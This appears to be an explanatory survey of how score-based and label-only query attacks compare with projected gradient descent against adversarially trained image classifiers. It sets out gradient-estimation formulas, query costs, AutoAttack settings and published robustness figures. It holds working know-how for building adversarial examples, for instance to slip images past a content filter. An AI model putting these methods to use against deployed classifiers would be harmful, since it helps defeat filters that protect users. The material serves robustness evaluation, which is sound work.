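# How close query-only adversarial attacks come to projected gradient descent on adversarially trained models

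## What is being compared, and how is the gap measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker takes a picture that a neural network labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, which makes the network put the picture in a different class. Some classifiers have real adversaries, such as a user who wants an indecent image to pass a content filter. Searching for failures also shows a model's worst-case behavior, which accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure.

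The damage an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can see. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the output, and use this to search for changes that make the network fail. An attacker working through an interface can only submit images and read what comes back. Having the copy is clearly better, and experiments can measure how much better it is against networks trained to resist attack, though the measurement needs some care.

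### Budgets and levels of access

Researchers limit the size of the change an attacker can make to an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace it with a picture of something else. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the change is usually measured with one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models with budgets that most papers share. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the l∞ budget is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The l2 budget on the same images is 0.5, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

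The l∞ and l2 budgets allow quite different perturbations. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. The l2 budget would let the attacker move one value by half its range if the rest stayed unchanged.

Attackers can have three levels of access to a model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights to compute gradients, the rates at which the model's error changes with each input value. A query-only attack submits inputs to the target and uses only the outputs. It is score-based if the attacker sees the model's score or probability for every class, and label-only if the attacker sees only the top class. Many papers call both kinds of query-only attack "black-box", and also use the term for attacks that compute a perturbation on another model and then try it on the target. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained in *Obfuscated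 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that authors overload such words. A paper's "black-box" figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access it assumes.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step computes

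$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The function sgn keeps only the sign, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly the step size $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed region around $x$, which for an l∞ budget means clipping each colour value to within ε of its original value. The steps increase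 the loss, but the method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight levels and a random starting point within it. Four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. The goal is to choose weights that solve

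$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which labelled images come, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for the outer problem. Neural networks do not meet its conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training all the same. Their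 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD.

### The universal-adversary conjecture

A defence trained against one attack might fail against another, but Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD was different, calling it a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, meaning those that rely on gradients. They took five images from the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 test data, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each one, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points were far apart, about as far as random points would be, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If 100,000 runs all end at nearly the same loss, a better gradient-based attack probably will not find a much higher one. They therefore conjectured that robustness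 against PGD brings robustness against every attack that uses only gradients.

They presented it as a conjecture and conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. All of those restarts also used the same algorithm on the same loss function, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an attack using a different loss would find.

Madry et al. expected attackers without gradients to do worse than attackers with them. They described "zero order" attacks, in which the attacker can evaluate the classifier on chosen inputs but gets no gradient back, and reported that their best models resisted these attacks much better than they resisted PGD. In their experiments, however, the attacker made adversarial images on a separately trained copy of the network and then tried them on the target. Seven-step PGD left the CIFAR-10 target with 50.0% accuracy when run on the target itself and 64.2% when run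 on the copy. No reported test had an attacker query the target repeatedly and adjust to the answers. The expectation was therefore a reasonable extrapolation for query-only attacks, but nobody had yet checked it on these models.

Later work improved on plain PGD. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the usual settings (sign steps, cross-entropy loss, a fixed step size) were sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tried. They also showed how an attack can miss an adversarial example even with random restarts. In one example, the input is one-dimensional and there are three classes. Only moving left eventually produces an error, but the score of the closest wrong class rises in both directions. An attack that moves towards whichever wrong class is closest therefore goes left or right depending on where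 it starts, and with two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time. Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn, and in this example it always succeeds.

On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released as a public challenge, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.03%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list the originally reported accuracy as 47.04% and reached 44.04% with their own ensemble. A drop of three points is modest for about three years of attack design. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues found that carefully tuned ordinary PGD was slightly stronger than MultiTargeted, lowering accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.36%. For these networks, then, the conjecture was nearly right about PGD as a method but too optimistic about PGD with its default settings. Changing the loss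 during a run also helps. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that runs combining cross-entropy with a second loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average, depending on the second loss, and that no single loss was reliable on its own.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that needs no tuning, so that a defence's inventors could not make it look good by choosing poor settings. Auto-PGD, or APGD, keeps the PGD step and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

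$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \nabla f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

$P_S$ is again the projection, $f$ is the loss under attack, and $\eta^{(k)}$ is the step size. The parameter $\alpha$, fixed at 0.75, sets the balance between the new step and the old direction. For l∞ budgets, the algorithm replaces the gradient with its sign, as PGD does.

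The algorithm's new feature is how it sets the step size, which starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. The algorithm decides whether to halve the step size at set checkpoints, which fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100 iterations. The search therefore explores during the long early stretch and refines during the shorter later ones. The step size halves if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

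The second change concerns the loss. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no decision, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. (This is one form of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby.) The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, avoids the problem:

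$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class and $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, so the numerator, and therefore the loss, is positive only when the model makes a mistake. The denominator is the difference between the highest logit of all, $h_1$, and the third highest, $h_3$. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss.

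Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness, using the same amount of computation for each attack. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. The difference was small on the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 44.56% under APGD and between 44.83% and 46.46% under PGD without momentum, depending on the step size.

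AutoAttack, which has become the standard test of robustness, combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, in a single run.
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, with one run towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation causing an error, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a score-based query-only attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries.

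Each white-box run has 100 iterations, for a total of up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues runs the attacks in order, each only on the images that every earlier attack failed on. This saves time, but because Square runs last, the results do not show how well it would have done alone. Croce and Hein report each attack separately on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which makes it possible to compare gradient-based and query-only attacks.

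### Why every figure is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Attacks can only give an upper bound on this value, because an attack that finds no error on an image may have missed one. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, and methods that prove robustness give lower bounds that are often far below it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call an attack's shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack, defined as the true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves.

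The bound is looser for some models than for others. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack until a further test, which used an approximate gradient for one component, lowered its score to 73.10% and dropped it from first place. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a later white-box attack lowered the top entry's score only from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack gives no indication of whether the bound is loose or tight, which is a central complaint of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their attack ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 held-out defences under l∞ and on at least 12 of 13 under l2, judged over a range of perturbation sizes.

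The best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best query-only attack, because anyone who has the weights can compute the model's scores and labels for any input, and so can run any query-only attack without a query limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) draws this conclusion and adds that when a test shows the reverse, the gradient-based attack probably needs fixing. The paper recommends checking this image by image, because two attacks can produce the same overall accuracy but succeed on different images.

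### The gap and the recovered share

Two numbers summarise the comparison. The gap is robust accuracy under the query-only attack minus robust accuracy under the white-box attack, in percentage points. The recovered share is the accuracy that the query-only attack removes, divided by the accuracy that the white-box attack removes:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{query}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{white}}}$$

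where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on unaltered images and the other two terms are the robust accuracies under each attack.

Croce and Hein tested the released Mądry CIFAR-10 network, which has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The strongest single white-box attack, APGD on the targeted DLR loss, lowers accuracy to 44.28%. The query-only Square attack lowers it to 53.10%, a gap of 8.8 points. Square therefore removes 34.04 points of accuracy, about 79% of the 42.86 points that APGD removes.

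The same gap in points can correspond to different recovered shares. If a white-box attack takes an undefended model from 95% clean accuracy to zero and a query-only attack takes it to 8.8%, the gap is again 8.8 points, but the recovered share is 91% because there was much more accuracy to remove.

Both also depend on the white-box attack chosen for comparison, and a poor choice flatters the queries. The following figures from Croce and Hein all concern the same network, with Square fixed at 53.10%:

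| White-box reference | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, step size 2ε | 46.46% | 6.6 | 84% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, step size ε/4 | 44.83% | 8.3 | 80% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 8.8 | 79% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 44.04% | 9.1 | 79% |

AutoAttack, in the last row, includes Square, so its result is not purely white-box. Its combined accuracy can never be higher than Square's, so a gap measured against it can never be negative and would hide the cases where Square beats the gradient-based attacks. The strongest single white-box attack is therefore a better reference. Square's accuracy was measured with 5,000 queries, and a larger budget might lower it further. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the gap would widen with a better white-box attack and narrow with a better query-only attack.

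Combining a query-only figure from one paper with a white-box figure from another can cause larger errors. Many attack papers report a success rate instead of robust accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original image correctly. Square's success rate against the Mądry network is 39% if it covers only images the network classified correctly before the attack, and 47% if it is the share of all test images the network gets wrong after the attack. Under the first definition, robust accuracy is clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, and the ratio of two success rates on the same model and images equals the recovered share. Under the second, that ratio is 84% instead of 79%.

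"Robust accuracy" also depends on the attack used and the number of images tested. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to Mądry's group and defines it as accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, while the leaderboards use AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened AutoAttack by cutting the iterations from 100 to 40 and leaving out FAB, and got accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

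Some papers fix no perturbation budget and instead report the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Calculating robust accuracy requires the full distribution of these sizes. Results at one budget also do not carry over to another. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε away from the leaderboard's l2 value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. "Query" also has more than one meaning. Their count includes every forward and backward pass through the network, but a query-only attacker cannot run backward passes.

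## How do query-only attacks estimate the gradient, and how many queries does that take?

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which a query-only attacker cannot compute. A score-based attacker can calculate the loss itself, because the cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which the model returns with every answer. The attacker can therefore estimate a slope by changing the image slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. A white-box attacker gets every slope exactly from one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas the number of queries a query-only attacker needs depends mostly on how many colour values the image has.

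### One colour value at a time

The most direct method nudges a single colour value up and then down and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g_k = \frac{L(x + h e_k) - L(x - h e_k)}{2h}$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 at the $k$-th colour value and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small constant. This is a two-sided finite difference, and its error shrinks with $h^2$. A one-sided difference is less accurate but takes about half as many queries, because it compares the loss after each nudge with the loss at $x$, which only needs to be queried once.

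Two-sided differences use two queries per value, so estimating one gradient for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for the ImageNet photo collection, has 150,528 values and needs 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take about 123,000 queries on the small image and six million on the large one.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences practical for attacks by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The name is short for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimization from function values alone. Each iteration picks 128 colour values, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those values. The loss is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. A trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class,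 and the logarithm keeps that class from swamping the others.

For large images, the attack searches over a coarse 32×32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit, which reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072 for a 299×299 image. If the grid is too coarse to contain an adversarial example, the attack moves to finer grids and samples most often in the regions where the perturbation has already grown.

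With enough queries, this method comes close to a white-box attack on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues fooled the network on every image they tried, with an average l2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack they adapted. But a run of 1,000 iterations takes 256,000 queries, and they allowed up to nine runs per image to tune one constant. On ImageNet, they stopped after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, and succeeded on 88.9% of images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's.

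### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every colour value at once, in a random pattern. A pair of queries then gives the slope along that pattern, and a sum of many patterns, each weighted by its slope, points roughly along the gradient. The method comes from natural evolution strategies, or NES, and the estimate is

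$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where $d$ is the number of colour values. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how far from $x$ the attacker probes. With $n$ directions, the estimate takes $2n$ queries. For small $\sigma$, the bracket is close to $2\sigma$ times the inner product of $u_i$ with the true gradient $g$, so the estimate is close to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$, whose average over random draws is exactly $g$. For larger $\sigma$, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over random points around $x$.

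Sampling in pairs, on opposite sides of $x$, removes a large source of noise. A single query returns the loss at $x$ plus a small change, and only the change depends on the slope. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point cancels the loss at $x$ and the curvature term, which are the same on both sides.

The attacker then runs PGD as usual, but with $\mathrm{sgn}(\hat g)$ in place of the sign of the true gradient at each step. With 100 directions per step and two queries per direction, a budget of 5,000 queries allows 25 steps.

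Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker must make the model output one particular wrong class, so they estimated the gradient of that class's probability. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images against Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale and a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single full gradient by two-sided differences would have taken 536,406 queries.

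Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an older method that differs from NES in its random patterns. Uesato and colleagues used a version in which every entry of the pattern $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. SPSA divides the difference in loss by each entry of $v$, where NES multiplies by it. The two operations are identical for entries of ±1, but a normal draw can fall very close to zero, and dividing by it would make the estimate extremely large. Uesato and colleagues found SPSA reliable but thought the choice among gradient-free methods relatively unimportant. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA came within four points of PGD.

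### How accurate the estimate is

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures the estimate's quality: 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. It follows from the formula above. Take a gradient of length 1. The part of the estimate that lies along the gradient averages 1. In each of the other $d-1$ directions the estimate contains only noise, with mean zero and variance $1/n$, so the noise has a squared length of about $d/n$. The estimate's total length is then about $\sqrt{1+d/n}$, and the cosine is roughly

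$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

| Image size | Colour values | Queries for a full two-sided gradient | Cosine, 10 directions | Cosine, 100 directions | Cosine, 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 301,056 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 299×299 | 268,203 | 536,406 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With 100 directions, the estimate is almost at a right angle to the gradient, even on a small image. A short step of length $s$ along the estimate still raises the loss by about $s\|g\|$ times the cosine of the angle between them, as long as that cosine is positive. The rest of the step is perpendicular to the gradient, where the loss is flat to first order. It uses up some of the perturbation budget but does little to lower the loss unless the surface curves sharply.

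The noise also averages out over a run. If the gradient stayed the same from step to step, 25 steps with 100 fresh directions each would be equivalent to one estimate from 2,500 directions. Its cosine would be 0.67 on a 32×32 image and 0.13 on a 224×224 image. The total number of queries therefore matters more than the number per step, as long as the gradient changes slowly.

### Why signs are enough under l∞

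Under an l∞ budget, the best small step moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker needs only the signs of the gradient's entries. Suppose all the entries are equally large. The noise in each entry of the estimate is then $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as large as the entry itself. With n = 100 directions, about 57% of the signs are correct on a 32×32 image and 51% on a 224×224 one. Wrong signs cancel right ones, so the step achieves 14% of the rise in loss that the true gradient would give on the smaller image and 2% on the larger. In real gradients the entries vary in size, which helps the attacker because the largest entries affect the loss most and their signs are the easiest to get right.

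Using the same 200 queries to test 100 colour values one at a time would give the signs of those 100 slopes exactly but no information about the rest. On the 32×32 image, that achieves only about 3% of the full rise. Random directions therefore have an advantage under l∞, but almost none under l2, where the exact slopes of 100 randomly chosen colour values also give a cosine of about 0.18.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how many gradient signs an attack needs by giving a one-step attack on ImageNet the correct sign for a random 20% of colour values and random signs for the rest. About 60% of all the signs were then right, and the step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images, with a budget of 0.05. Under the equal-entries assumption, an attacker would need about 200 random directions to get 60% of the signs right on a 32×32 image, and nearly 10,000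 on a 224×224 one. The experiment used an undefended network, which an inexact step can easily fool. On an adversarially trained network, a step using the exact gradient fails on many images and may only just succeed on others, so a step with a fifth of its effect is less likely to be enough.

### Priors over time and over neighbouring pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also asked whether a better formula could estimate the gradient more accurately from the same queries. Each pair of queries gives one linear equation about the gradient, so $n$ pairs give $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. The standard solution is least squares, which picks the shortest vector that satisfies all the equations. They showed that least squares is optimal, meaning it has the lowest variance, when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient, and that NES gives nearly the same answer when $n$ is much smaller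 than $d$.

The proven bound on the difference between the least-squares and NES estimates is loose. For ten queries in 300,000 dimensions, it allows their inner products with the gradient to differ by half the gradient's squared length, although each inner product is only about 1/30,000 of that squared length. The cosine similarity between each estimate and the gradient shows more clearly how close the two methods are. With $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, least squares gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/d}$, which for 100 directions on a 32×32 image is 0.180, compared with 0.178 for NES.

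To do better, an attacker therefore needs prior knowledge of the gradient, which is easy to get from the previous step and from the image itself. Successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9 along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet, so attackers who estimate each gradient from scratch discard most of what they learned from the last step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over square tiles keeps much of its direction. Tiles six pixels wide reduce the number of unknowns in a 299×299 image from 268,203 to about 7,500. With 100 directions, this raises the cosine between the estimated and true gradients from 0.02 to about 0.11, before allowing for the detail that tiling loses.

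The attack combines these priors through bandit optimization, a framework for repeated choices in which the chooser learns only the payoff of the option taken. It keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient, stored at tile resolution, and repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a random pattern $u$ and form two variants of the guess, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$.
2. Query the model at the current image shifted slightly along each variant.
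3. Move $v$ towards the variant that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Take a step on the image along the updated $v$, and carry $v$ over to the next round.

The attack updates the image after every two queries, whereas NES might use 100 or more for a single step. The attack's gradient estimate is poor at first and improves over later steps.

Against undefended Inception-v3, with an l∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. The bandit attack failed on 11.6% with the time prior alone and on 4.6% with both priors. On the images that NES solved, the bandit attack with both priors needed 703 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES. On VGG16, with an l2 budget, the bandit attack failed more often than NES (17.2% against 11.6%), though Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had tuned it on Inception-v3 and did not retune it for VGG16.

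### Learning a distribution of perturbations

NES, SPSA and the bandit attack all move one image step by step. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, instead look for a whole distribution of perturbations, from which most samples fool the model. The distribution is a normal cloud with mean $\mu$ and fixed width $\sigma$, and the attack adjusts $\mu$ to minimize

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)}\left[f\left(\mathrm{proj}_S(g(z))\right)\right]$$

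Here $g$ is a fixed function that turns a sample into a valid image (not the gradient), and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ clips that image to the perturbation budget. The loss $f$ is the margin by which the correct class beats the highest-scoring wrong class, with negative values set to zero. In each iteration, the attack draws 300 samples, queries the model on each, and rescales the losses to mean zero and standard deviation one. It then shifts $\mu$ towards samples with low losses and away from those with high losses.

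The update for $\mu$ is close to the NES formula without the pairing, so the attack still estimates a gradient, but of $J$, which is smooth in $\mu$ even where the network is not. NES probes around the current image, where some probes may fall outside the budget, and projects only after taking a step. NATTACK projects every sample before querying, so each query tests an image within the budget and the loss values already reflect that limit. Li and colleagues attribute much of NATTACK's advantage over NES to this order and to NES's unstable gradient estimates on networks that are not smooth.

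The attack draws 300 samples per iteration for up to 600 iterations, so it can use 180,000 queries on one image, 36 times Square's limit in AutoAttack. Li and colleagues shorten the search with a second network that predicts a good starting $\mu$ from the image, and often succeed within 100 iterations, or 30,000 queries. They train that network on successful attacks against training images, and the per-image count excludes the queries those attacks used.

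### Convergence rates

For smooth losses, the cosine formula gives a simple estimate of how many queries an attacker should need in principle. Suppose the loss curves by at most $M$ in any direction. A step of length $s$, in a direction whose cosine with the gradient $g$ is $c$, then raises the loss by at least $sc\|g\| - Ms^2/2$. The best step length is $c\|g\|/M$, which guarantees a rise of $c^2\|g\|^2/2M$. An exact gradient has $c=1$, while an estimate from $n$ directions has $c^2 \approx n/(n+d)$. Matching the guarantee of one exact step therefore takes about $(n+d)/n$ estimated steps, or $2(n+d)$ queries at two queries per direction.

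The cost thus grows in proportion to the dimension, and choosing a different number of directions per step does not avoid it. On a 32×32 image with 100 directions per step, it comes to 6,344 queries for each exact step, slightly more than the 6,144 of plain finite differences. (Ilyas and colleagues refer readers to Nesterov and Spokoiny's work of 2017 for a rigorous analysis.)

Real attacks need far fewer queries than this, because the guarantee covers the worst case. If the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget, the budget, rather than the curvature, limits the step, and the gain shrinks with $c$ instead of $c^2$. How much adversarial training makes the loss more linear is a separate question. Networks built from piecewise linear units also have kinks, where no finite $M$ exists.

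Even if $M$ were known, a convergence rate would not determine the gap between query-only attacks and projected gradient descent. As Chen and colleagues note, the proofs for gradient-free methods guarantee convergence near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The perturbation at that point may not be the worst one, or even cause a misclassification. Robust accuracy depends on how many images cross the decision boundary before the queries run out.

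### Lower bounds on queries

In separate theoretical work, *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) studies the minimum number of queries an attack needs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. They get the classifier's labels for $q$ inputs they choose, then must fix a rule for perturbing every possible input without making further queries. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack could. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ that allows an attack to succeed for 99% of training sets.

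Their main theorem uses a counting argument. With two classes, there are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of $q$ answers, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. If each rule works against only a small fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training might have produced, then $2^q p$ must be at least 0.99, and $q$ must be at least $\log_2(0.99/p)$. For example, if each rule works against one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Classifiers whose decision boundaries vary a lot from one training set to the next are therefore harder to attack.

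Głuch and Urbanke apply this to two simple learners on a task with two parallel line segments in the plane. The first is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. To come within a fixed factor of the best possible attack, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so learning one stretch reveals nothing about the others. The second learner fits a straight line to the data, which the attacker can locate with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

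The other learner is a network with one hidden layer and squared activations, which has to separate two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. For a simplified model, in which the errors fill one randomly rotated cap of the sphere, they prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $d$. They conjecture that the same holds for the network itself. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, because it takes about that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid.

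A further theorem covers any learner with an ordinary error rate $\delta$ and a worst-case error rate $\eta$ under attack, provided that no point within the attacker's reach is misclassified with probability above $C\delta$ over the draw of the training set. The query complexity is then at least $\log_2(\eta/3C\delta)$. This bound is weak at realistic error rates. The released Mądry CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary error of 12.9% and an error of 55.7% under the strongest single white-box attack. With $C=1$, and ignoring the theorem's restriction to two-class tasks, the bound is about half a query. One of the concentric-sphere networks had an estimated ordinary error of $10^{-20}$ and a worst-case error of one half, for which the bound is still only about 64 queries.

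The counting argument also assumes a different setting from the attacks above. It needs yes-or-no answers, while a list of class scores can carry far more information. A real attacker queries separately for each image instead of committing to one rule in advance. The target of half the white-box errors is also modest, since Square already achieves 79% of the white-box attack's reduction in accuracy on the Mądry network.

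### A guarantee of success

Głuch and Urbanke show that some attackers must fail, but *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that an attack must succeed. Its method is not query-only, because it trains a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker holds. The attacker queries the target to label about 300 images, trains a small surrogate network on those labels, and runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. If the resulting image also fools the target, the attack ends. Otherwise the attacker adds the image and the target's label for it to the training data, shrinks the search region around that image, and starts another round.

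The proof makes three assumptions about the surrogate. It must reproduce the target's label on every queried image, with half the difference between its top two scores exceeding some margin $\tau$. Its gradients must stay below a bound $\gamma$. And the white-box attack must succeed against it in every round. If each round shrinks the distance between successive images by at least a factor $r<1$, the attack finds an adversarial example for the target after roughly

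$$\frac{\ln(\varepsilon\gamma/\tau)}{\ln(1/r)}$$

rounds. With $r=0.99$, their setting, and $\varepsilon\gamma/\tau=100$, that is about 460.

Successive images eventually lie so close together that the surrogate's scores cannot change enough between them to alter its decision. The surrogate therefore gives the newest image the same label as the previous one, and the target had supplied that label for the previous image. The label is wrong because, by assumption, the newest image fools the surrogate, so the target had already misclassified the previous image.

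But the third assumption takes for granted much of what an attacker wants to find out. Suppose the target classifies every image within the budget correctly. The surrogate must then agree with it, with a margin, on all the queried images. Once the search region is small enough, the surrogate's bounded gradients prevent it from misclassifying any image there. The white-box attack on the surrogate then fails, so the guarantee no longer applies. Some images probably are robust in this sense on an adversarially trained network, and nobody can say in advance which ones.

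Chistyakova and Pautov argue that an attacker can check the assumptions in practice, and their attack succeeded on every test image. However, they attacked standard image classifiers and report no results for adversarially trained models. The average l∞ change on CIFAR-10 was between 0.05 and 0.07, well above the RobustBench budget of 8/255 (about 0.03).

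## How do search attacks succeed without estimating a gradient?

An l∞ budget lets the attacker move each colour value by up to ε, so the allowed images form a box around the original. Successful perturbations usually lie at the corners of this box, where every value has moved up or down by the full ε. An attacker who searches only the corners just has to choose a plus or minus sign for each colour value, and can compare two choices by querying the model on both. This doesn't require knowing how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

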